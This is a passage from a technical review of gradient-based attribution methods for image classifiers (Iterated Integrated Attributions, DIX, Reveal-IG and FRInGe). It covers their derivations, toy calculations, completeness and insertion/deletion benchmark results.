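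Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, object that Manifold Integrated Gradients depends on a generator as well as the classifier. Their path uses only the classifier, starting at $x$ and changing the image until the predicted probabilities are nearly equal for all classes. This removes the generator's biases but also its learned model of what images look like. Like SIGMA's walk, the path could end at what is effectively an adversarial image. Martino and Tschiatschek add penalties for rough images and rough changes, which amounts to a very simple hand-written model of natural images.

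The same trade-off appears in testing. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that insertion and deletion tests often push images outside the data distribution, and propose filling the masked regions with a diffusion model. This makes the test images more realistic but makes the score depend on a generator. If the same diffusion model built the path and filled in the test images, an attribution method could score well partly because both steps rely on what that model learned about images.

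## Repeated integration over several layers

The methods so far integrate along one path at a time, through either the pixels or one layer. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), one of the methods compared with BEE in its experiments, integrates over several layers in turn. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for image classifiers. IIA sums over a fixed grid of scaling factors rather than drawing them at random, but one can read that sum as an average over independent random factors, each uniform between 0 and 1.

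### The nested integral

As before, let $H$ compute a layer's activations from the image and $G$ compute the class score from them. The double version, IIA2, has five steps:

1. Scale the image towards its baseline: $z_0 = b_0 + a_0(x - b_0)$.
2. Run the scaled image up to the chosen layer, which gives the activations $h = H(z_0)$.
3. Scale these activations towards a baseline of their own: $z_1 = b_1 + a_1(h - b_1)$.
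4. Run the rest of the network on $z_1$ and compute an integrand $q$ from $z_1$ and the gradient there.
5. Multiply $q$ by $h - b_1$ and average over all combinations of $a_0$ and $a_1$.

In symbols, the map is

$$m = \int_0^1\!\int_0^1 (h - b_1)\circ q(z_1)\;da_1\,da_0 ,$$

where $\circ$ again multiplies entry by entry, and $h$, $b_1$ and $z_1$ all change with $a_0$. The factor $x - b_0$ does not appear. IIA2 therefore attributes the score to the layer's units, averages over dimmed versions of the image, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

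The triple version, IIA3, also scales the layer before the last one. Each factor takes ten steps from 0.1 to 1, so IIA2 has 100 combinations and IIA3 has 1000. Because the steps are fixed, the same image always gets the same map.

In a convolutional network, the baseline for a channel is its smallest activation anywhere in the image, while the baseline for a vision transformer's attention matrices is zero. The choice of baseline may matter less inside a network than it does for pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which uses IG on a layer's activations to measure the influence of visual concepts, compared a zero baseline with average activations and with random noise, and found that the attributions changed little. That test covered only five concept-class pairs, and agreement between baselines doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

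### The integrand

For convolutional networks, Barkan and colleagues use the activation times its gradient, $q(z_1) = z_1\circ\nabla G(z_1)$, the same product that BEE later used. They expect the useful regions to be those where a filter responds strongly and the class score depends on that response.

For vision transformers they use Gradient Rollout. Let $A_k$ be the attention matrices in block $k$, one for each attention head, and let $D_k$ be the gradients of the class score with respect to them. Averaging $A_k\circ D_k$ over the heads gives a single matrix $M_k$, and the method multiplies across all $B$ blocks:

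$$R = (I + M_1)(I + M_2)\cdots(I + M_B).$$

The row of $R$ for the special first token contains one number for each image patch, and the method arranges these numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. With two blocks, the product expands to $I + M_1 + M_2 + M_1M_2$. Barkan and colleagues report that adding the matrices works about as well as multiplying them, so the products of matrices from different blocks seem to contribute little. Because Gradient Rollout uses every block, even a version of IIA that scales only the last layer includes attention from the whole transformer.

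### What the attributions sum to

A network with one input and one hidden unit shows why IIA loses completeness. Let $h = x^2$, let the output be $h^2$, and explain $x = 1$ with both baselines at zero. The output rises from 0 to 1, so IG gives the input an attribution of 1.

In IIA2, scaling the input by $a_0$ makes the hidden unit $a_0^2$, and scaling that by $a_1$ gives $z_1 = a_1a_0^2$. The gradient of the output there is $2a_1a_0^2$. With the plain gradient as the integrand, the attribution is

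$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 a_0^2\cdot 2a_1a_0^2\;da_1\,da_0 = \int_0^1 a_0^4\,da_0 = \tfrac15 .$$

The inner integral is ordinary IG on the hidden unit, so it accounts for the whole output of the scaled input, which is $a_0^4$. The outer integral then averages that output over all the scaled inputs. For any network, the plain-gradient version sums to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_0}\big[F(z_0) - G(b_1)\big],$$

so it explains the average score of the dimmed images relative to the layer's baseline. This is another case of a random end point changing the total.

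With the activation-times-gradient integrand, the attribution is smaller again:

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 a_0^2\cdot a_1a_0^2\cdot 2a_1a_0^2\;da_1\,da_0 = \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac17 = \tfrac{2}{21} .$$

Scaling more layers lowers the total further. If the square of the hidden unit becomes a second hidden unit, and the method scales the input and both units, even the plain-gradient version gives a total of only $1/15$.

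Shrinking every attribution by the same factor does not affect insertion and deletion scores, but the error from the coarse grid could. In the scalar example, ten steps per factor give 0.279 instead of 1/5, and 0.152 instead of 2/21. The size of the error depends on how the output curves, so in an image it may differ between regions and change the ranking.

As with plain IG, using the middle of each step removes most of this error, so 100 points give 0.198 with the plain gradient. Drawing 100 random pairs of scaling factors would also give a smaller error than the original grid, with a standard deviation of 0.033 around the correct value, whereas the grid overshoots it by 0.079.

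### The cost of another integral

Each added integral multiplies the number of combinations by ten. Scaling the image and all twelve attention layers of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, would require $10^{13}$ combinations, so Barkan and colleagues stop at three integrals.

The combinations require different amounts of compute. IIA2 runs only ten dimmed images through the bulk of the network, and the 100 combinations pass only through what follows the last layer, which in a ResNet is an average over positions and a linear layer. IIA3 also runs 100 scaled representations through the last block and 1000 through the final layers.

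According to Barkan and colleagues, IIA takes about as long as IG when the GPU can process all the combinations in one batch, although the amount of computation still grows with the number of combinations. For more than three layers, the scaling factors could be drawn at random instead, because Monte Carlo error shrinks at the same rate however many factors there are. But a single draw may vary more with each added layer.

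### How IIA performed

Barkan and colleagues tested IIA on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with five classifiers and eight metrics. IIA3 equalled or beat every comparison method in every test. On ResNet-101, however, Grad-CAM, which uses a single gradient and no integration, had a slightly higher insertion score than IIA2.

IIA2 had a clearer lead on tests that multiply the image by the map and run the classifier on the result. Multiplying by the map raised the classifier's confidence for 43% of images with IIA2 and 37% with Grad-CAM. Barkan and colleagues also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and IIA's maps changed substantially. This shows that IIA does more than trace edges, though maps that depend on the weights can still be misleading.

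Their ablation varies what the method scales. These scores are for the correct class, multiplied by 100:

| What is scaled | Combinations | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain IG | – | 37.55 | 13.46 | 35.07 | 17.90 |
| Image only, map from last layer | 10 | 44.54 | 15.28 | 45.86 | 16.31 |
| Last layer only | 10 | 45.38 | 14.36 | 41.66 | 18.19 |
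| Image and second-to-last layer | 100 | 46.82 | 10.32 | 50.24 | 14.76 |
| Image and last layer (IIA2) | 100 | 48.05 | 12.82 | 50.49 | 13.12 |
| Image and last two layers (IIA3) | 1000 | 48.53 | 12.16 | 51.26 | 12.38 |

Scaling both the image and the last layer works better than scaling either alone. Adding a third integral improves results by less than one point and requires ten times as many combinations. Barkan and colleagues write that scaling the layer alone works better than scaling the image alone. This is true on seven of the eight metrics for ResNet-101, but on ViT-Base, scaling the image alone works better on six.

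On ResNet-101, the second-to-last layer gives the best deletion score. Its grid is 14 by 14, compared with 7 by 7 for the last layer. Barkan and colleagues attribute the result to this finer grid, which lets the map pick out a smaller area. The score of 10.32 is close to the 10.42 that fine-tuned BEE reached by selecting among eight maps for the predicted class. But when used as a mask, the finer map raises the classifier's confidence for only 21% of images, compared with 45% for IIA2. On ViT-Base, where both layers have the same resolution, the last layer is better on every metric.

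The gain from the second integral on ResNet-101 is hard to derive from the formula. As in the calculation for BEE, if $G$ gives the class score before the softmax, it has a constant slope $w$ with respect to an activation $a$ in the last block. If the channel's baseline is zero, which is common after a ReLU, the image-only version gives $wa^2$ and IIA2 gives $\tfrac12wa^2$ for each dimmed image. The two maps should then rank the positions almost identically, yet their insertion scores differ by 3.5 points. Taking the class score after the softmax could explain the difference, because the gradient of that score changes direction as the activations shrink.

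### Integrating within layers and averaging the maps

*Deep Integrated Explanations* (DIX; Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) uses several layers without nesting the integrals. It scales one layer at a time, leaving the image unchanged, computes a map for each layer, and averages the maps. Each added layer therefore adds ten steps, whereas in IIA it multiplies the number of steps by ten. DIX uses the same baselines and integrands as IIA and, like IIA, involves no random sampling.

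In the scalar example, integrating the plain gradient over the hidden unit gives 1, as completeness requires. The extra activation factor reduces this to 2/3, so DIX loses completeness as well.

Both papers report scores for the predicted class, which allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Combinations | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
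| DIX, last layer | 10 | 47.53 | 13.72 | 49.38 | 13.06 |
| DIX, last two layers | 20 | 48.09 | 12.84 | 49.51 | 12.62 |
| DIX, last three layers | 30 | 48.91 | 13.36 | 50.59 | 12.16 |
| DIX, last three layers, plain gradients | 30 | 47.88 | 14.52 | 49.33 | 13.12 |
| IIA2 | 100 | 48.01 | 13.18 | 49.31 | 12.89 |
| IIA3 | 1000 | 49.12 | 12.74 | 50.71 | 12.25 |

DIX with three layers scores within about 0.2 points of IIA3 on insertion, using 30 scaled representations instead of 1000. On deletion, IIA3 is better on ResNet-101 and slightly worse on ViT-Base. The activation factor improves each measure by about one point. It makes the maps sharper because, in the last layer of a ResNet, an activation twice as large gets roughly four times the attribution.

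On the insertion metric for ResNet-101's predicted class, plain IG on pixels scores 9.25 points below IIA3. Most of the gap, 7.66 points, again comes from moving to the last layer. Averaging over two further layers accounts for 1.38 points, which leaves 0.21 for the nested integrals. This split is approximate because DIX and IIA3 use different sets of layers.

Nesting may help more when the map is used as a mask. On ResNet-101, IIA3 raised the classifier's confidence for 43% of images, compared with 37% for DIX with three layers. IIA3 also caused a smaller average drop in confidence, 12.8% compared with 16.0%. Barkan and colleagues call the average drop a problematic metric because a mask that hides nothing gets a perfect score.

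### Two different results for the same setting

How much iteration helps depends heavily on the score for a single layer, which the two papers report differently. "Last layer only" in the IIA ablation and "DIX, last layer" describe the same calculation, with the same baseline, integrand and number of steps, but the insertion score for ViT-Base is 41.66 in the first case and 49.38 in the second. Scaling the image as well improves the score by almost nine points if the lower figure is right, but adds nothing if the higher one is.

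The IIA ablation explains the correct class and the DIX experiment explains the predicted class, but this difference is unlikely to account for the gap. The IIA paper reports results for both classes on ViT-Base, and insertion is slightly higher for the correct class. The plain IG scores for ViT-Base are identical in the two ablations on all eight metrics, even though the ablations are labeled as explaining different classes, so at least one of those labels is probably wrong.

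BEE's ablation does not independently settle the matter, because its ResNet-101 scores for "IG on activations" match those of single-layer DIX. They are probably the same results, which include the extra activation factor. BEE's lead over IIA is only over IIA2, and Barkan and colleagues obtained it with best-of-eight selection.

### Later tests by other groups

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) supports integrating over activations in a vision model, but it tested only a single integral, not nested ones. It measures how concepts in one layer influence a later layer by removing or restoring those concepts and recomputing the later activations. Among the attribution methods it compared, IG with the earlier layer's activations scaled from zero to their full values best identified the influential concepts.

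The results for integration are less favourable in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B produce a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the units with the highest attributions, replaced all others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

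The choice of units mattered more than integration. With IG, attributing to the neurons inside the model's feed-forward layers gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than attributing to those layers' outputs. RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass, beat IG with ten passes in almost all settings. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the model's preference almost completely. However, RelP changes how the gradient passes through the network, so its success does not show that a plain gradient would do as well as IG.

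## Paths through distributions instead of averages of paths

Most of the methods so far compute gradients at individual images and then combine the resulting maps. Murphy and Shrestha object that sampling more baselines or paths doesn't change the basic procedure, because the model is still evaluated at one point at a time and every irregularity there enters the map. Not all the methods they list average over random draws, since SIX keeps its best map and IIA uses a fixed grid. Murphy and Shrestha's alternative, Reveal-IG, averages the model's output first and then attributes the change in that average.

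### Attributing an average output

Reveal-IG replaces each point on the path with a probe distribution, a distribution over inputs that starts broad and narrows around $x$. For a continuous input, the simplest probe gives feature $i$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, independent of the other features. The quantity to explain is the expected output

$$G(\mu,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z)\big], \qquad z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i, \quad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

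As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the means move towards $x$ and the standard deviations shrink. Each feature now has two numbers that change, and its attribution adds up the effects of both:

$$a_i = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \mu_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,dt}_{\text{mean term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_0^1 \sigma_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\,dt}_{\text{variance term}} .$$

Murphy and Shrestha write the second term using the logarithm of the variance, which gives the same value. By the chain rule, the attributions sum to the expected output at the end of the path minus the expected output at the start, but only if both terms are included.

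On the small function $F = x_1^2x_2$, the expected output is $G = (\mu_1^2 + \sigma_1^2)\,\mu_2$. Let both means rise from 0 to 1 and both standard deviations fall from 1 to 0, so that $\mu_i = t$ and $\sigma_i = 1-t$. Then

$$a_1 = \int_0^1 \big[2t^2 - 2t(1-t)\big]\,dt = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13,$$

$$a_2 = \int_0^1 \big[t^2 + (1-t)^2\big]\,dt = \tfrac23 .$$

IG from a black baseline gives $(2/3, 1/3)$, so Reveal-IG reverses the split, although both sum to 1.

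The second pixel gains attribution because the first pixel is uncertain. On IG's line both pixels start at zero, so raising the second one has almost no effect at first. Under the broad probe, the first pixel's square averages 1 at the start, so the output responds to the second pixel immediately. The mean terms give the first pixel 2/3, as in IG, and the second pixel also 2/3, for a total of 4/3. The variance term then subtracts 1/3 from the first pixel's attribution, because removing uncertainty about a squared quantity lowers its average and therefore the expected output.

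The general rule comes from two theorems that *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) proves for normal distributions. The derivative of $G$ with respect to a mean is the expected gradient, as in SmoothGrad, and its derivative with respect to a variance depends on the expected curvature:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z)\Big], \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i^2} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}(z)\Big].$$

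As the variance shrinks, a feature loses credit where the output curves upwards in it and gains credit where the output curves downwards, so a feature can receive credit even when its mean doesn't change. For $F(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, IG with a zero baseline gives zero, while Reveal-IG gives $-1$, because learning that $x$ is 0 lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.

### When the order of averaging doesn't matter

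Averaging attributions and attributing an average sound like different operations, but for these probes they give the same numbers. Differentiating $F(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)$ with respect to $\sigma_i$ produces $\varepsilon_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, so the two terms of the attribution combine:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z)\Big(\frac{d\mu_i}{dt} + \varepsilon_i\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}\Big)\Big]dt = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\,z_i'(t)\,dt\Big].$$

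The expression inside the last average is an ordinary path attribution along the path that the image $z(t)$ takes when the noise pattern $\varepsilon$ stays fixed and only the means and standard deviations change. The proof swaps an average and an integral, much as Kamalov and colleagues did to reduce their random baselines to one weighted integral.

If the means and standard deviations change linearly and the final width is zero, each route is a straight line from a noise image to $x$. Gaussian Reveal-IG then averages IG over noise baselines, which makes it Expected Gradients with noise in place of training images. Averaging IG over standard normal baselines on the small function does give $(1/3, 2/3)$, so the reversal comes from the choice of baselines and not from moving the path into a space of distributions. With a nonzero final width $\sigma_{\text{final}}$, each line ends at $x + \sigma_{\text{final}}\varepsilon$,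 and the method resembles GradientSHAP except that the same noise pattern appears at both ends. If the width follows another schedule, the routes bend, but the equality still holds.

This conclusion, which Murphy and Shrestha do not draw, weakens their objection to sampled paths. The order of operations does matter when a method does something other than take a plain average. If it keeps the best of eight maps or takes absolute values before averaging, the result is generally not the attribution of any average output. Reveal-IG differs from methods that take plain averages only in which noise it uses and how much of that noise remains at the end.

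### The image version and its final width

For photographs, the probe treats every colour channel of every pixel as an independent normal variable. After the usual normalisation, a mean of 0 is the dataset's average colour and a standard deviation of 1 is its typical spread. The path starts with these values, which look like static when sampled, and ends at the photograph with some noise left on it. By default, this remaining noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{final}} = 0.25$, or roughly 14 of the 255 brightness levels.

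The software takes 50 steps along the path. At each step it draws ten noisy images, runs the network on them and differentiates the output with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary backpropagation. One explanation therefore uses gradients at 500 noisy images. On a ResNet-50 this takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG with 50 steps.

The curvature formula offers another way to estimate the variance term. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this formula needs the matrix of second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation, while differentiating through the noise takes less computation but gives noisier estimates. For a ReLU network, differentiating through the noise is clearly better. The class score before the softmax is piecewise linear, so the software would compute second derivatives of zero almost everywhere and miss the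 creases, where all the curvature is. Differentiating through the noise captures this curvature because noisy images land on both sides of a crease.

Murphy and Shrestha varied the final width on the ResNet-50. The middle two columns of the table give the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, one for pixels ranked by the size of their attribution and the other for positive attributions only. The object share is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the object. Higher is better in every column.

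| Final width | Sensitivity-n | Ranked by size | Positive only | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.537 |
| 1/16 | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.194 | 0.576 |
| 1/8 | 0.075 | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.585 |
| 1/4 | 0.080 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 |
| 1/2 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.597 |
| Chosen per image | 0.067 | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.609 |

With a fixed width of 1, the probe never narrows, so the variance term is zero and the method amounts to running IG on a heavily smoothed model. It still beats the width of 1/256 in every column, so leaving noise in the end point matters more for these scores than revealing the input completely. Narrowing helps up to a point, since 1/4 does better than 1 on three of the four measures and about equally well on the object share. Murphy and Shrestha also saw the maps lose focus at widths below about 1/8.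 This is probably because the gradients close to $x$ are noisy, as they are for any path that ends exactly at the photograph.

The row for a width of 1/4 is identical to the method's main result, so the same tests were used to choose the width and to evaluate the method. This probably inflates the scores very little, because the neighbouring widths score almost as well.

The version that chooses a width per image uses a binary search to find the largest width at which the expected class score stays above 95% of its value on the clean photograph. This version puts the most attribution on the object but does worse than the fixed width of 1/4 on the other measures.

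Because the end point is random, completeness holds only for the expected output. On the small function, a final width of 0.25 raises the total attribution from 1 to 1.0625. The per-image search limits how far the expected score can fall below the clean photograph's score, but a fixed width does not.

Reveal-IG also accumulates most of its attribution late on the path. Across 100 images, IG, Guided IG and Blur IG accumulated most of theirs early, while Expected Gradients spread it almost evenly. Murphy and Shrestha think late accumulation better fits the idea of revealing information, but it may only reflect that a classifier recognises little until most of the noise is gone.

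### Structure that lies far from the input

Murphy and Shrestha also tested the methods on functions of two variables, where one can plot the whole attribution field. They moved a small bump in the output around a circle centred on the baseline and recorded the attribution at the fixed point $(1,1)$. IG's attribution changed substantially as the bump crossed the line from the baseline to $(1,1)$, even though the bump stayed far from $(1,1)$ itself. They call this effect a shadow, and it was weaker for Reveal-IG.

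The shadow can be large. Suppose a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 0.1 is centred at $(0.55, 0.45)$, just beside the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The output is practically zero at both ends of the line, yet IG gives about $(0.69, -0.69)$. The bump's upward and downward slopes along the line cancel, but its slope across the line keeps the same sign, so those contributions add up. With the probe from the earlier example, whose width falls from 1 to 0, Reveal-IG gives about $(0.02, -0.03)$. The lines from different noise images pass the bump on both sides and mostly miss it. Any sufficiently broad set of baselines should reduce a shadow similarly.

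Another diagnostic connects Reveal-IG with the Shapley value. In the version of the Shapley value used here, a feature is unknown until its turn comes and then takes its exact value. Murphy and Shrestha split this jump into $k$ smaller reductions in uncertainty and averaged over the orders in which the features' reductions can be interleaved. With two features, there are two orders for $k=1$ and six for $k=2$. As $k$ grew, the Shapley value's patterns along the coordinate axes weakened and became closer to those of Reveal-IG.

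On the small function, with the same normal reference as before, this average works out to

$$a_1 = \tfrac13\Big(1 - \tfrac1k\Big), \qquad a_2 = 1 - a_1 .$$

The ordinary Shapley value, $k = 1$, is $(0, 1)$. The first pixel gets nothing because $x_1^2$ is 1 at the explained input and also averages 1 when $x_1$ is unknown. Two steps give $(1/6, 5/6)$, and many steps approach Reveal-IG's $(1/3, 2/3)$. The first pixel gets credit only when its spread shrinks gradually, because the average of $x_1^2$ then falls to 1/2 halfway and returns to 1 while the second pixel is rising. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that splitting the jump into steps brings back a choice of path, which the Shapley value avoids.

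### Tabular data

Adding normal noise to a table can create values that make no sense, such as 2.7 bathrooms in one house. The tabular version therefore draws only values that occur in the training data and changes how likely each one is. For feature $i$ it uses

$$q_{\tau_i}(z_i) \propto p_{\text{data}}(z_i)\,\exp\!\big(-(z_i - x_i)^2/\tau_i\big),$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the feature's distribution in the training data and $\tau_i$ is a temperature that falls along the path. If the values 0, 1 and 2 are equally common and the observed value is 2, a very high temperature gives each a probability of one third. At $\tau_i = 1$, the probabilities are 1%, 27% and 72%.

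Only the probabilities depend on the temperature, so the model's own gradient is unnecessary. With $d_i = (z_i - x_i)^2$, differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \tau_i} = \frac{1}{\tau_i^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[F(z)\,\big(d_i - \mathbb{E}[d_i]\big)\Big].$$

This is the covariance between the output and the feature's squared distance from its observed value, divided by $\tau_i^2$. As the temperature falls, a feature gains credit if values close to the observed one go with higher outputs. Because the formula uses only the model's outputs, the method also works for decision trees and other models without useful gradients.

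A shared temperature schedule would favour some features, since a feature that nearly always has the same value is almost known at the start. Murphy and Shrestha therefore set the temperatures so that every feature's entropy, a measure of its remaining uncertainty, falls at the same relative rate, from 99% to 5% of its starting value. The path starts close to the full training distribution but not exactly at it, so the reference output differs slightly between explained inputs.

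The computation uses 40 steps with 40 draws each. For a small network trained on bicycle-rental data, it takes about 1.5 seconds per explanation, roughly a thousand times as long as IG.

Both versions draw the features independently. For images, this rules out realistic intermediate pictures. For tables, it combines values from different rows, so a draw from housing data could describe a district whose homes average more bedrooms than rooms. The model's output for such a district counts towards the expected output like any other.

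Correlated probes would produce more plausible inputs, but a correlation involves two features, and Reveal-IG's formula doesn't specify how to divide the correlation's effect between them. For normally distributed probes, the average over paths suggests multiplying each feature's gradient by that feature's own movement in each draw.

### FRInGe and the distribution over classes

Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients (FRInGe), by Martino and Tschiatschek, follows a path through a different kind of distribution, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the $C$ classes. The path leads from the prediction for $x$ to the uniform distribution, so there is no baseline image to choose.

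Fisher–Rao geometry measures the distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$. Taking the square root of every probability turns each prediction into a point on a sphere, because the squares of these roots sum to 1. The distance is twice the angle between the points:

$$d(p,q) = 2\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}.$$

The shortest route is an arc of a great circle, which passes through

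$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)\,\sqrt{p} + \sin(\alpha\theta)\,\sqrt{q}}{\sin\theta},$$

and squaring the entries of $s(\alpha)$ turns each point back into probabilities. With two classes and an initial prediction of $(1, 0)$, the midpoint of the arc is $(0.85, 0.15)$, whereas averaging the probabilities would give $(0.75, 0.25)$. The measure stretches the region near certainty. A fall from 99% to 90% covers about two and a half times the distance of a fall from 60% to 51%.

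The classifier needs images, so FRInGe must find some whose predictions follow the arc. Starting at $x_0 = x$, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick the next point on the arc and compute the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between it and the current prediction.
2. Find a direction $v$ by solving $(M + \lambda I + \gamma_1 L^\top L)\,v = g + \gamma_2 L^\top L\,x_k$.
3. Move to $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta v$, with limits on how far the image and the prediction may change.
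4. Average the gradients of the class score at the two images, multiply by the movement, and add the result to the map.

Reversing the signs at the end gives attributions for the change from the end point back to $x$.

The matrix $M$ expresses the geometry in image space. It is given by $M = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels, and $\tfrac12 v^\top M v$ approximates how much a small change $v$ in the image changes the prediction. $M$ shortens the step in directions where the prediction is very sensitive. The operator $L$ measures roughness, so the terms with $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ favour smooth changes and smooth images.

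The experiments give little evidence that the geometry itself improves the maps. On ResNet-18, the insertion score was 0.358 when the images moved straight down the gradient $g$, and 0.347 with the matrix $M$ but no smoothing. Smoothing the image as well as using $M$ raised the score to 0.409, and also smoothing the direction raised it to 0.492. On all six networks, $M$ without smoothing scored slightly worse than plain descent on both insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek say they have not isolated the effect of the geometry under matched smoothing. Every variant also followed the same arc, so the comparison does not test the arc against a simpler sequence of predictions.

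FRInGe-B reduces computation by grouping all classes except the explained one into a single class. Without smoothing, $v$ is a multiple of $g$, so the geometry affects only the length of each step. With smoothing and separate tuning, FRInGe-B scored better than full FRInGe on insertion and deletion for five of the six networks.

The images may not reach the uniform prediction. On ResNet-50, even without a limit on the change in the image, the walk stopped at predictions about as uncertain as a choice among 90 equally likely classes, when the target was 1000. The limit makes the integration more accurate but usually leaves the end point further from the target. Completeness holds only approximately, and only for the image reached. With the limit in place, the sum of the attributions differed from the change in the class score by 1% on ResNet-18 and by 42% on ResNet-50. An explanation took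 55 seconds on ResNet-18, compared with 2.9 seconds for IG with 300 steps, partly because the steps must run one after another.

FRInGe computes ordinary gradients at single images along one path, without random sampling or averaging, so the objection to querying the model point by point fully applies to it. The objection also applies to the transport paths of Zhang and colleagues, whose flow moves whole distributions but explains each image along a single curve.

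FRInGe and Reveal-IG also define the absence of information differently. Reveal-IG removes information from the input, though the classifier may still favour some class when given only static. FRInGe removes the preference from the output, which may leave the image almost unchanged, as it did in one example without smoothing. Consider a classifier for a disease that affects 10% of patients. A sensible prediction for a patient about whom nothing is known is 10%, which is roughly where Reveal-IG should start if the classifier handles the method's broad probes well. FRInGe's uniform reference is 50%, and an image that produces this prediction would contain considerable evidence of disease. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other reference predictions, so a user could choose 10%, but their experiments use only the uniform one.

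## What the comparisons between methods show

The 2026 papers on Reveal-IG and FRInGe each test a new method against older ones on the same images. The new methods' results call for some caution because their designers also chose the tests and settings. This is less of a concern for comparisons among the older methods, since neither pair of researchers had a stake in whether, for example, Expected Gradients beats IG.

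### Results on photographs

Murphy and Shrestha used 1000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The scores below are again insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. Pixels are ranked by positive attributions only ("positive") or by absolute value ("size"). Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) is a variant of IG that concentrates on the part of the path where the class score changes fastest.

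| Method | Steps or draws | ResNet-50, positive | ResNet-50, size | ViT-B/16, positive | ViT-B/16, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.073 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 0.020 | 0.165 | 0.053 | 0.326 |
| IG | 50 | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.164 |
| Expected Gradients | 50 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.198 | 0.149 |
| Guided IG | 200 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.243 | 0.225 |
| IDG | 50 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.260 | 0.280 |
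| Blur IG | 50 | 0.085 | 0.199 | 0.269 | 0.366 |
| Reveal-IG | 500 | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.377 |

Reveal-IG has a large lead only when the comparison takes the signs of the attributions into account. When only their size counts, Blur IG is slightly ahead of Reveal-IG on ResNet-50 and slightly behind it on ViT-B/16, and the 95% intervals overlap on both models.

SmoothGrad does much worse on positive attributions than on attributions ranked by absolute value, at least partly because the sign of a gradient doesn't match what the test measures. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, whereas the test depends on whether the pixel's current value gives a higher score than its replacement. For example, suppose $F(x) = -x$ and a dark pixel has a normalised value of $-1$, where 0 is average brightness. The gradient is $-1$, but IG from a baseline of 0 gives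 $+1$, because the pixel's darkness raises the output. Multiplying SmoothGrad's map by $x_i - b_i$, each pixel's value minus its baseline value, would make the signs comparable.

Sensitivity-n also uses the signs of the attributions, and Reveal-IG again has the highest correlation, at 0.080 on ResNet-50 against 0.036 for the runner-up, Guided IG. Reveal-IG is still a very poor predictor, because a correlation of 0.080 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how the score changes when random sets of pixels are removed.

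IG and Expected Gradients each used 50 gradients. On positive attributions, Expected Gradients was 0.010 better than IG on ResNet-50 and 0.011 worse on ViT-B/16. On both networks, it placed a smaller share of its positive attribution on the object than IG did. Averaging over training images therefore brought no consistent benefit here, although 50 single draws from a pool of 100 images also leave a lot of Monte Carlo error.

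### What the extra gradients buy

Reveal-IG used ten times as many gradients as IG, but IG probably would not gain much from using that many. Martino and Tschiatschek ran IG on 64 images with the Inception-v3 network, and its insertion scores were 0.651 with 100 steps, 0.653 with 200 and 0.652 with 300. More steps make the integral more accurate, but it was already accurate enough with 100.

The budget matters more for Expected Gradients and SmoothGrad, because ten times as many draws would cut their Monte Carlo error by a factor of 3.2. The image tests did not use that many draws for either method, so the table does not show how well averaging over training baselines or noisy copies can work.

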